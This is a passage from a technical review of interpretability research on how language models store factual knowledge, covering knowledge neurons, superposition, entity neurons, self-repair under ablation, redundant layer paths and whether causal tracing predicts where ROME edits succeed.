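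The study is a single-author preprint that covers 20 prompts and one layer of a small model. Balogh accepts that middle layers may promote correct answers, as Geva and colleagues found, and leaves open whether his account applies to BERT. It may not, because Dai and colleagues found that two facts from different relations shared almost no neurons in that model.

### Neurons for a question

Another group of researchers kept the idea of knowledge neurons but gave up the assumption that each fact has a fixed set of them. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, searched for neurons separately for each wording of 27,610 PARAREL facts in GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. If $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of neurons for wording $i$, their consistency score is

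$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons in more than one } \mathcal{N}_i}{\text{number of neurons in any } \mathcal{N}_i}$$

A fact counted as inconsistent if it scored below 0.1. In GPT-2, 42% of facts were inconsistent under all three search methods tested, compared with 55% in Llama-2-7B and 77% in Llama-3-8B.

Chen and colleagues use this evidence to propose "query localization", the idea that for inconsistent facts, the neurons are tied to the wording of the question, and attention selects which of them become active. When the researchers weakened the strongest attention connections, activations dropped in the neurons for that question but changed little in other neurons. This fits the proposal, but attention also brings the subject and relation to the position of the answer, so weakening it would probably reduce these neurons' activations even if the proposal were wrong.

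The wordings of a fact can all share a neuron and still get a low consistency score. Suppose a fact has nine wordings with four neurons each. One neuron is the same for every wording, and the other 27 are all different. The score is then 1/28, or about 0.04, so the fact counts as inconsistent.

### What the paraphrase filter can answer

Dai and colleagues' filter would keep only that neuron and discard the other 27. The filter is the natural answer to the objection that knowledge neurons depend on wording, because the procedure already assumes that many of the neurons found with a single prompt are irrelevant. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) similarly argues that a search with one prompt per fact may find the wrong neurons, and recommends several prompts in several languages.

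Chen and colleagues' experiments partly support this defence. For inconsistent facts, changing the activations of neurons shared by the other wordings affected the answer much less than changing the question's own neurons. Erasing the neurons for one wording hardly affected answers to the others. In Llama-3-8B, this erasure scored 0.34 out of 1 on the original wording and 0.04 on the others. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40 but doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

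They got a better balance by choosing neurons whose scores were both high and stable. For each neuron, they took the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its attribution scores across the wordings and ranked the neurons by

$$0.7\,\mu - 0.3\,\sigma$$

Erasing the top neurons in this ranking scored 0.30 on the other wordings and raised perplexity by only 9%. So even for facts that Chen and colleagues call inconsistent, some neurons matter across several wordings. But the ranking uses the same wordings as the test, so the result doesn't show that the erasure would work on new wordings.

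The filter does not resolve the problem raised by the grammar results, because Niu and colleagues also applied it, using 1,000 sentences in place of the paraphrases, and the neurons for grammatical number passed. It also would not remove Balogh's general-purpose neurons, which score highly on almost any prompt and therefore on every wording of a fact. Removing those requires a comparison with other facts, such as QRNCA's filter for common neurons.

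## How can a fact be stored across many neurons?

A neuron that scores highly on every wording of a fact, and on few other facts, may still hold only part of that fact, along with parts of several others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. Each feature is a pattern over several neurons, and the patterns overlap, so the network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions.

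### Six facts in four neurons

Four neurons are enough to store the mothers of six people. Four neurons form six different pairs, so we can give each person a pair of their own. Each neuron is active, with an activation of 1, for the three people whose pairs include it. Its output vector adds 1 to the logits of those three people's mothers. When the prompt is about person A, neurons 1 and 2 are active:

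| Mother of | Pair of neurons | Push from neuron 1 | Push from neuron 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For each of the six people, the right name wins by 1, although neither neuron singles it out. If all six names start out equally likely, neuron 1 has a contribution score of 0.38 on the prompt about A and the same score on the prompts about B and C. Zeroing it leaves A's mother tied with D's and E's, so the neuron would also pass an ablation test. Someone who tested only A would not know that the ablation damages the predictions for B and C just as much.

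With 100 neurons there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so the number of available patterns grows much faster than the number of neurons. However, wrong answers also get some of the push. The scheme also fails if two facts come up at once. If A and F were both active at the same position, all four neurons would fire and every name would get a score of 2. Facts about people mostly avoid this problem, because a model rarely has to look up two people at the same token.

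### Athletes and their sports

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how a real model stores facts in superposition. They chose facts about people partly because a single token of a name seldom identifies the person. Adam Smith shares one token with Adam Driver and the other with Will Smith, so the model has to combine both tokens to identify him.

The Google DeepMind team studied Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers, on prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Each prompt began with an example about golf, so as not to favour any of the possible answers. The team selected 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. They point out that this filter probably let in some lucky guesses.

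The researchers then removed as much of the model as they could. A single attention head in layer 16 was largely responsible for extracting the sport from the athlete's name. They turned its weights into a fixed linear readout, which identified the sport correctly for 98% of the athletes. Next they removed the text before the name and all attention from layer 2 onwards (counting from 0). Accuracy was still 85% when they read the sport after layer 6, and up to 94% when they kept more layers.

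For two-token names, they could also replace the first layers with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. The resulting small model adds the two vectors, passes the sum through MLP layers 2 to 6 and reads off a sport. It was right for 86% of the athletes, compared with 33% for random guessing. A linear readout trained on the summed vectors alone got about 50%, so the five MLP layers supply much of the information.

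This agrees with the three-stage account, in which early MLP layers add associations at the subject's last token. The choice of final layer is somewhat arbitrary, since accuracy rose fairly steadily with each added layer and the team could have stopped almost anywhere between layers 4 and 15. The five layers contain 51,200 neurons, far more than the 1,500 athletes, so storing these facts alone wouldn't require using the same neuron for several athletes. But the model also has to use these neurons for everything else it has learned.

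### Combining a first name and a surname

Adding the two name vectors creates a difficulty. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but that is no reason to think that someone called Michael Duncan does. Let $w$ be a neuron's input vector and $m$, $j$, $t$ and $d$ the vectors for the four names. Then

$$w\cdot(m+j) + w\cdot(t+d) = w\cdot(m+d) + w\cdot(t+j)$$

If the names of both real players activate a neuron above some threshold, the name of at least one invented player must do so too. So no neuron in a layer that reads the summed names can fire for exactly the basketball players.

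One way around this is to use many neurons that each respond to some wrong names, but not the same ones. A neuron might fire whenever "Michael" or "Tim" comes before "Jordan" or "Duncan", which wrongly includes Tim Jordan. Other neurons would cover other groups of athletes, so only a real player would get consistent support from all of his neurons, as in the example with six mothers. Nanda and colleagues called this single-step detokenization. Each neuron would read the names directly and output everything the model has stored about the player.

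If that were right, the five layers could work without one another's output. But when the researchers replaced what one MLP layer passes to another with an average, performance dropped significantly, especially when the connection started at layer 2. They note that layer 2 might only rescale the names in a way that later layers expect, so this result isn't conclusive.

A better test used nine facts about Michael Jordan, including his shirt number and his part in the film *Space Jam*. If this hypothesis were right, the same neurons should matter for all nine. The team ablated each neuron in the five layers separately and found that its effect on one fact had little correlation with its effect on another. The only moderate correlation was between his NBA draft year and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

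The researchers also checked whether the neurons that supply the sport detect the full name themselves. For each neuron they computed

$$\bar a(\text{Michael Jordan}) - \bar a(\text{other first name, Jordan}) - \bar a(\text{Michael, other surname}) + \bar a(\text{neither name})$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation. The result is 1 for a neuron that fires only for the full name, 0 for one that responds to each name separately, and −1 for one that fires for either name. By comparing the values before and after the activation function, the Google DeepMind team estimated how much of the signal for the full name arose in the neurons that pass it to the attention head. The median was about 23%. Earlier neurons must have detected much of the combination already, which rules out a single step. The team warns that the calculation involved many subjective choices.

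Their other hypothesis had two steps. The first few layers would turn each full name into a nearly arbitrary vector, as a hash function does, so that Michael Jordan no longer resembled other Michaels. Later neurons would then look up the sport from this vector. The pure form of this hypothesis also failed. It predicted that the sport would not be linearly readable until the lookup began, but a linear readout improved gradually through the layers, with a bigger step between layers 4 and 5. It also predicted that the early layers would process all names alike, but the MLP layers produced larger outputs for known athletes than for invented name combinations, even in layer 1.

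The Google DeepMind team found some evidence for a weaker version. If an MLP layer preserved the sum of the two names, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same average as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Most of the layers were 60% to 70% of the way to losing this relationship completely. However, a layer could lose it as a side effect of other work, and the team admits that the weaker version is very hard to disprove.

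One neuron in layer 5 was more active for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, equivalent to the typical probability of the right answer falling from 85% to 75%. Replacing it with zero lowered that probability to 57%, so the neuron's apparent importance depends heavily on the type of ablation. The neuron would probably score highly for many baseball players, but it can't distinguish one from another. It also fires on the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links".

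### A table without readable steps

Nanda and colleagues concluded that they had largely failed to explain how the five layers turn a name into a sport. They think this is because the task has no general rule to learn. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help a network work out that George Brett plays baseball. We can hope to find a general rule's intermediate results in a network's activations, but when the network memorises arbitrary pairs, there may be nothing to find between the name and the answer except rough early versions of the answer.

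They also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of integers. These were no easier to interpret, even though the researchers knew all the data and could generate as much as they wanted. They therefore recommend treating the early MLP layers as a lookup table that gives each known name a vector, and studying how the rest of the model uses that vector.

The recommendation is reasonable, but the failure doesn't prove that the layers have no readable steps. The team tested two hypotheses, acknowledged that there are many others, and studied one kind of fact in one model. In a later review, Nanda called the results fairly negative and said they had persuaded him to look for other approaches.

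### Neurons for single entities

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found that changing a single neuron in one model could make the model lose or regain facts about one particular person or place. This seems hard to reconcile with the idea that a fact is stored across many neurons. The title refers to an old idea in neuroscience that a brain might have a single cell for one's grandmother.

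They searched seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for neurons selective for 200 popular people, places and other entities. For each one they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They expressed each activation as a number of standard deviations $z$ above or below the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts, and ranked the neurons by

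$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

The score favours neurons that respond strongly and equally to all prompts about an entity. It doesn't compare the entity with similar ones, so a neuron for politicians in general could rank first for Donald Trump. Yona and colleagues also used only two prompts per entity, which makes the standard deviation in the denominator unreliable. A neuron with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.001 scores 1,000, while one with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 1 scores only 400. A high score therefore only makes a neuron a candidate, and the evidence has to come from the interventions.

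The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, where 99% of the top neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. The researchers multiplied each neuron's activation by factors from 1 down to −3. At −3, the model's score for facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 substantially affected their own entity without disrupting the model.

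For the opposite test, they replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector there to an average over entities, and activated the neuron for the missing entity. The first token of a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of 109 questions that it could answer with the name present. The figure was 1.8% with the average vector alone or with a neuron for the wrong entity. The gap is large, but the researchers chose the best of nine activation strengths for each entity, which they admit may exaggerate the effect.

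The same neuron also came first for most misspellings of "Barack Obama" and for "Paris" in several scripts. It seems to respond to more than one exact string of tokens. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same top neuron. But the results were much weaker in other families of models:

| Model | Neurons that passed the ablation test, out of 200 | Entities that then passed the activation test |
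|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The last column allows up to five neurons per entity, though in Qwen2.5-7B one was enough for 74 of the 75.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Identifying Michael Jordan is different from storing his sport, so neurons that identify a person mostly don't store facts about them. A neuron for Obama could signal to later layers that the prompt is about him without storing his wife's name. Nanda and colleagues thought it fairly likely that Pythia has an internal feature for "is Michael Jordan", but they didn't expect it to occupy a single neuron.

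The results for the nine facts about Jordan are harder to reconcile with entity neurons. If one neuron gave access to everything the model knows about him, ablating it should affect all nine facts, and neurons' effects on different facts should correlate more than they did. However, the experiment covered only one athlete, and Yona and colleagues didn't test Pythia. Their results for Llama and Mistral suggest that some models have few entity neurons.

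The interventions also differ in strength. Suppose four neurons each add 1 to the model's representation of Obama. Setting one of them to zero leaves 3, which may be enough for the model to recognise him. Multiplying its activation by −3 leaves 0, because the reversed neuron cancels the other three. The result at −3 shows that the neuron can disrupt recall, but not that the model depends on it alone. The activation test has a similar weakness, because it used strengths of up to 200 times the neuron's normal difference from the average.

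The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have 113,664 neurons, and Wikipedia has articles on millions of people, places and works, so the model couldn't give each entity its own neuron in these layers. Even among the 200 popular entities, some share a top neuron: Madrid with Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, which is where the researchers measured the activations, so these neurons may respond to the word more than to the entity. A mixed system seems plausible, with a few neurons nearly dedicated to famous names and overlapping patterns of neurons for the rest.

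### How many parameters do the facts need?

Theory gives another reason to expect overlap. If each of $F$ subjects can have any of $V$ answers, there are $V^F$ possible sets of facts. A network with $W$ parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bW}$ different settings, so to be able to store any of these sets it needs

$$bW \ge F \log_2 V$$

Storing the first names of 10,000 people's mothers, with 1,000 possible names, takes about 100,000 bits, or 50,000 parameters if each holds two bits. Giving each person a separate neuron would take about 123 million parameters in a gated layer with vectors of 4,096 numbers, because each neuron has 12,288 parameters.

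An MLP can get much closer to the minimum if facts share neurons. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that the number of facts an MLP can store grows in proportion to its parameter count, apart from logarithmic factors. In their one-layer transformer, attention weights could store the facts instead. For suitable answer vectors, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) removed the remaining gap in the growth rate.

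Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a simpler construction that shows what such sharing could look like. Each neuron has random input vectors. If $a_r(k_j)$ is neuron $r$'s activation for subject $j$ and $y_j$ is the vector of that subject's answer, the neuron's output vector is

$$v_r = \sum_j a_r(k_j)\, y_j$$

Every neuron thus stores part of every fact. When the layer receives subject $i$, neuron $r$ adds $a_r(k_i)\,v_r$, which includes the correct answer's vector multiplied by $a_r(k_i)^2$. These coefficients are never negative, so the correct answer's vector adds up over the neurons, while the contributions from other facts partly cancel. The neurons with the largest coefficients would tend to score highest, but only because their random input vectors happen to match the subject. A ranking of neurons in this network would therefore reflect real, repeatable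 differences between them, but it would not show where the fact is stored.

If the subjects' and answers' vectors point evenly in all directions, the correct answer's lead over its closest competitor is at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}}$$

where $m$ is the number of neurons, $d$ is the length of the vectors and $C$ is a constant. The 1 is the signal and the other term is the interference from other facts. Apart from the logarithm, doubling the number of neurons makes room for twice as many facts. A lead just above zero is enough for a perfect input, but attention usually delivers an imperfect copy of the subject, so inside a transformer the lead has to be larger. Garcia and colleagues report that the construction by Nichani and colleagues needs 10 to 104 times as many parameters as a refined version of theirs for the same number of facts.

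Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe the opposite design, in which every neuron is readable. They store complete triples and give every subject, relation and answer a vector at right angles to all the others. Each pair of a subject and an answer has three neurons, one to recover each part of a triple from the other two. For the neuron that recovers the answer, the input vector is the sum of the subject's vector and the vectors of all relations linking the pair. The prompt supplies the sum of a subject's vector and a relation's vector. The dot product of this sum with the neuron's input vector is 2 if both the subject and the relation match, and 1 if only one does. The activation function squares these values, so the correct answer gets a total of 4 and every wrong answer gets 2.

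With 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers, this design takes three million neurons. Huang and colleagues note that the network can be much smaller if the vectors aren't at right angles, with a parameter count that grows almost in proportion to the number of subjects times the number of relations.

These constructions show what weights could do, and training may produce something different. But *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) reports that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent reached the best possible growth in capacity in some settings. Training can therefore produce efficient storage, at least in small artificial tasks.

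### Are learned features a better unit?

If facts are patterns over neurons, it might help to look for the patterns directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few learned features, each with its own vector. A transcoder is similar but predicts the MLP layer's output from its input. Ye and colleagues compared both with the original neurons. These are their results for one middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

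| | Neurons | Ten most active neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the output reproduced | 100% | 16% | 70% | 64% |
| How well a description predicts activity | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.790 |
| Interpretable to a person, out of 50 | 14 | 18 | 15 | 27 |
| Success in changing one attribute | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

For the second row, the researchers had a language model describe each feature and then predict from the description where the feature would be active. The learned features did a little better than the neurons, but keeping only the ten most active neurons removed most of the difference. Even an untrained network scored 0.679. The only annotator for the third row was one of the researchers, who judged the features without knowing their origin. The transcoder did best there, although many of its features responded only to surface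 patterns such as a particular word.

The last row, which is closest to factual recall, measures whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital. All four methods almost always failed. They did much better at leaving the entity's other attributes unchanged, but an intervention that does nothing would get a perfect score on that.

The learned features also differ from the neurons. About 41% of the layer's neurons had no similar transcoder feature, and 66% of the transcoder's features had no similar neuron. The transcoder may have separated patterns that overlap in the neurons, or it may have created features that the model doesn't use. Ye and colleagues couldn't determine which.

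Even a perfect feature for "plays basketball" wouldn't show how the model stores the fact. Nanda and colleagues hadn't tried sparse autoencoders on the athletes, but they expected the method to help describe the vector at "Jordan", not to explain how the MLP weights produce it. If the feature is spread over a whole layer, that explanation would still require working out what every neuron contributes.

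## Can a fact be removed or changed where the scores point?

If many neurons each hold part of a fact, zeroing the few with the highest scores may leave enough of it for the model to answer. Dai et al. and Liu et al. both found that ablating their selected neurons usually weakened recall without eliminating it. The remaining neurons may already have been sufficient, or the rest of the network may have compensated for the loss.

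### Self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how a network responds when it loses a layer. They used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla and 1,209 prompts from CounterFact. They compared two measures of each attention and MLP layer's importance at the last token: its direct effect on the logit of the model's top prediction, and its total effect, which is the drop in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

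Ablating a layer also disturbs the layers above it, so the researchers expected it to do at least as much damage as the direct effect suggests. For most prompts and layers, it did less. To find out why, they measured the direct effect (DE) of every later layer $l$ before and after the ablation and added up the changes:

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{l} \left(\mathrm{DE}_l^{\text{after}} - \mathrm{DE}_l^{\text{before}}\right)$$

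The compensation came from two sources. When they ablated attention in layer 18, for example, attention in layer 20 began to push the answer harder than before. The late MLP layers, which often push the top prediction down, also eased off once attention was no longer pushing it up as much. An invented example shows how the two add up:

| Push on the answer's logit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
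| Ablated attention layer | +2.0 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Late MLP layers | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Total | +1.5 | +0.9 |

The ablated layer contributed 2 to the answer, but removing it reduces the total by only 0.6, because the later layers make up the other 1.4, or 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues found about the same share in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. They call this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

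A small drop after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component did little in the normal run. McGrath and colleagues suggest that important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. It is unclear why a model would learn to repair damage that never occurs in normal use. This model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and that had been an earlier explanation. The experiment removed whole layers at the last token, so it doesn't show how much a model compensates for losing ten neurons, or for damage at the subject's tokens.

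Later layers can counteract earlier ones even when nothing has been removed from the model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, a layer's output tended to point partly against that of the layer before it. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 1 means the same direction. If both outputs are equally long, the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one added.

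The correction grew roughly in proportion to the earlier layer's output, so removing that output would also remove part of the correction, and the net loss would be smaller than the output itself. Contribution scores leave out this correction. But Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, so the correction can't explain results from GPT-2 models.

### Separate sets of neurons for the same fact

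Self-repair involves components that change their behaviour after damage, but a model could also store the same fact in two places from the start. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a fact with ten knowledge neurons. Suppressing either neurons 1 and 2 alone or neurons 3, 4 and 5 alone hardly changes the answer's probability, but suppressing all five lowers it substantially. The researchers conclude that each set stores the fact and that the model needs at least one of them.

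They call these sets degenerate knowledge neurons, a term from biology, where different structures can perform the same function while each also does other work. Each set may also help to store other facts. Erasing the first set could therefore damage those facts while leaving the target fact intact.

Checking every combination of ten neurons would take 1,024 tests, and each further neuron doubles the number. The 2023 method therefore looks only for pairs. It suppresses each knowledge neuron separately, keeps those whose suppression hardly lowers the probability, and then suppresses these two at a time. If suppressing both lowers the probability by more than a threshold, the pair counts as degenerate.

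Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, removed the limit of one neuron per set. They defined the distance between two neurons as 1 divided by the strength of their connection, grouped neurons that lay close together, and kept the groups that could each produce the answer alone. In GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, this gave two to eight groups per fact. As long as one group was left unsuppressed, the answer lost less than 20% of its probability. Suppressing the last group as well raised the total loss to about 40% to 60%.

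This sudden drop fits the idea of separate copies, but the saturation of probabilities near 1 can produce it too. Suppose the correct answer leads its only competitor by 6 logits, and each of two groups supplies 3 of them:

| Groups left | Lead in logits | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 0.998 |
| One | 3 | 0.953 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |

Removing one group lowers the probability by less than 5%, and removing both lowers it by half, although each group contributes the same amount to the logit. This explanation applies only to answers the model is very confident about. Reporting the drop in logits alongside the drop in probability would help separate the two cases.

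Even with all the groups suppressed, the answer kept about half its probability on average. Other parts of the network must therefore also support it, including neurons the attribution method didn't select.

### A minimal path through the layers

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for this kind of redundancy in whole layers. They asked which layers must process the subject's tokens for a model to answer correctly, and whether a different set of layers would also work. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they used 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly with a single token. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which should be completed with "German".

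The researchers first find out when the model can stop processing the name. They copy the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer into every later layer, so that the name's representation stops changing while the model processes the other tokens as usual. They call this locking. The earliest layer at which they can lock the name and still get "German" is where its representation becomes sufficient.

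On average, this was layer 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, though for some facts it was as late as layer 15 or 20. The result agrees with earlier evidence that the subject's vector gains most of the necessary information in the early and middle layers. It doesn't show that the vector already encodes "German" by then, because the last token still passes through the whole network, and later layers could derive the language from other information about Merkel.

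The second step is to find out which of the earlier layers are necessary. The researchers use a prompt about another person, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which the model completes with "English". To skip some layers, they pass Merkel's vectors directly to the next layer on the path and fill the skipped layers with Gates's vectors. Later tokens that attend to the name in a skipped layer then get information about Gates. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need those layers to process Merkel's name.

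The search skips as many layers as possible at each step. In the researchers' illustration, the representation suffices at layer 9:

1. The search tries to send Merkel's initial vectors straight to layer 5, but the model answers "English", so this jump is too long.
2. A jump to layer 4 still gives "German", so layer 4 becomes the first layer on the path.
3. From the output of layer 4, the search makes the longest jump that works, which is to layer 8.

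It continues until locking the output of the latest layer gives the right answer. Hochman and colleagues call the resulting path minimal if removing any layer from it would make the model fail, even if a shorter path exists.

### A second path

The third step repeats the search without requiring the path to end where the representation normally suffices. The path can now continue to the last layer, and because the search always takes the longest jump it can, it tends to find paths through deeper layers.

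| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer where the representation suffices, average | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Length of the first path, average | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Length of the second path, average | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Layer where the second path ends, average | 13.93 | 18.06 |

(The lengths count the initial token vectors as one step. Qwen's two averages of 7.97 are a coincidence.)

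Most facts needed several layers, which is evidence against the idea that a single MLP layer looks up the whole answer. The "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen better than Llama, since two thirds of Llama's first paths skip no layers. A second path counts as different even if it shares some layers with the first, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that most facts have two entirely separate paths. But the second paths ended about ten layers later on average and relied mainly on deeper layers.

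Hochman and colleagues also joined the beginning of one path to the end of another. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of the prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. Their search doesn't try every combination of layers, so there may be many more working paths than they found.

The final representation on a path was often not enough by itself. In another test, the researchers gave it only to the layers above the path and used the other person's vectors everywhere below. The first path then failed for 44.5% of the prompts in Llama and 56.1% in Qwen. In those cases, later tokens must also get information about the subject from the earlier layers.

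The order of the relations by path length changed between the two models, and between first and second paths. In some cases, naming a place's continent took fewer layers than naming a company's headquarters, which might suggest that more specific facts need longer paths. Because the order was inconsistent, a longer path for one relation is weak evidence that its facts are harder to retrieve in general.

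The main caveat is that a model may never use the second paths in a normal run. Hochman and colleagues say these could be remnants of training that the model can use only when someone intervenes. The location of the paths also depends on the intervention. They ended about three to four layers later when the researchers filled the skipped layers with the subject's own most recent vectors instead of another person's. Still, a normally unused path matters for removal, because it might let a model recover a fact after an edit disables the usual path.

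### Rank-one editing

To change a fact instead of removing it, we can add a new association that outweighs the old one. Rank-one editing (ROME), the method of Meng and colleagues, does this in a single MLP layer. The layer's output vectors $v_i$ form the columns of a matrix $W$, which multiplies the vector $a$ of neuron activations. The edit adds the product of two vectors to this matrix:

$$W' = W + u\,c^{\top}, \qquad W'a = Wa + (c \cdot a)\,u$$

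The vector $c$ detects the subject. Its dot product must be near 1 with the activations for that subject, such as the Space Needle, and near 0 with those for other subjects. ROME uses statistics from a large collection of text to distinguish the subject from the others. When the layer detects the subject, it adds the vector $u$, which ROME optimises to make the model produce the new answer, such as "Paris" instead of "Seattle".

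The edit replaces each neuron's output vector $v_i$ with $v_i + c_i u$, so every neuron in the layer can change a little, each by a different multiple of the same vector $u$. ROME therefore doesn't require identifying which neurons stored the old fact, but it does require choosing a layer. Meng and colleagues chose it using causal tracing averaged over many facts, which led them to layer 6 for GPT-J.

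### Does tracing predict where an edit works?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this reasoning holds for individual facts, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Tracing located many of these facts outside the layers that editing methods usually change, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, editing a fact should work better in the layers where that fact has a strong tracing effect.

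The researchers edited each fact separately in nine different layers and measured two things for each layer. The tracing effect was the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored the MLP outputs in a window of five layers. The rewrite score was the increase in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase:

$$\frac{P_{\text{after edit}} - P_{\text{before edit}}}{1 - P_{\text{before edit}}}$$

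An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.95, because it achieves 0.93 of a possible 0.98.

At layer 6, the two measures had a correlation of −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where tracing effects were stronger. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variance in the rewrite score they could predict from the choice of layer, the tracing effect, or both:

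| Task and method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing effect |
|---|---|---|
| New answer, ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| New answer, fine-tuning one layer | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| New answer in other wordings, ROME | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Erasing the old answer, ROME | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Correct answer despite noise, fine-tuning five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

(Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples.)

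The first row is less striking than it looks because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation in success for tracing to predict. Most of the variance that the layer explains probably comes from failures in the last layer. But the small variation can't explain all the results, since success varied more for fine-tuning and for other wordings, and tracing still added very little.

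The fourth row is the most relevant to removal. For 489 facts whose answers were probable enough to erase, Hase and colleagues minimised the probability of the old answer instead of installing a new one. Knowing where tracing had located the fact was no more useful for this than for installing a new answer.

The last row comes from a task the researchers designed to resemble tracing, in which they added noise to the subject and trained the model to give the correct answer anyway. Even here, tracing added only about three percentage points, the largest gain for the rewrite score in any of their tasks. The results also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and when the researchers measured the effects only at the subject's last token.

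### Tracing and editing as different questions

Hase and colleagues argue that tracing and editing answer different questions, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows which activations carry information about the answer in a given run, whereas editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the output. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model gathers in others, and hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

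Suppose layers 5 to 9 together give "Seattle" a lead of 3 logits over "Paris". An edit in layer 15 that adds 8 logits to "Paris" would switch the answer to "Paris" without changing layers 5 to 9. The edit would get a high rewrite score even though the old association would still be there. For the same reason, a successful edit in layer 6 doesn't confirm that the old fact was in layer 6.

Hochman and colleagues propose another explanation for the mismatch. If the model has to transform the subject's vector several times, an edit could succeed by changing any necessary step, even one that doesn't contain the fact. They didn't test this directly, because they copied activations in their experiments and didn't change weights.

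The results also don't show that every method of choosing a location is useless. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B on altered facts while allowing only certain neurons to change. They then tested the altered facts, older facts that the model was supposed to keep, and the altered facts in other words. These are the accuracies for Llama-2-7B:

| Neurons allowed to change | Altered facts | Older facts | Altered facts, other wordings |
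|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerate knowledge neurons | 68.2% | 62.9% | 59.9% |
| Other knowledge neurons | 64.7% | 60.8% | 51.9% |
| The same number of random neurons | 48.0% | 48.0% | 41.0% |
| All neurons | 69.2% | 35.7% | 59.9% |

Training only the degenerate neurons taught the model almost as many altered facts as training all neurons, and the model forgot far fewer older facts. Neurons chosen by attribution were better places to write new facts than random neurons. This doesn't show that the chosen neurons stored the old versions of the facts, because a neuron that strongly influences answers may be easy to train whatever it stores.

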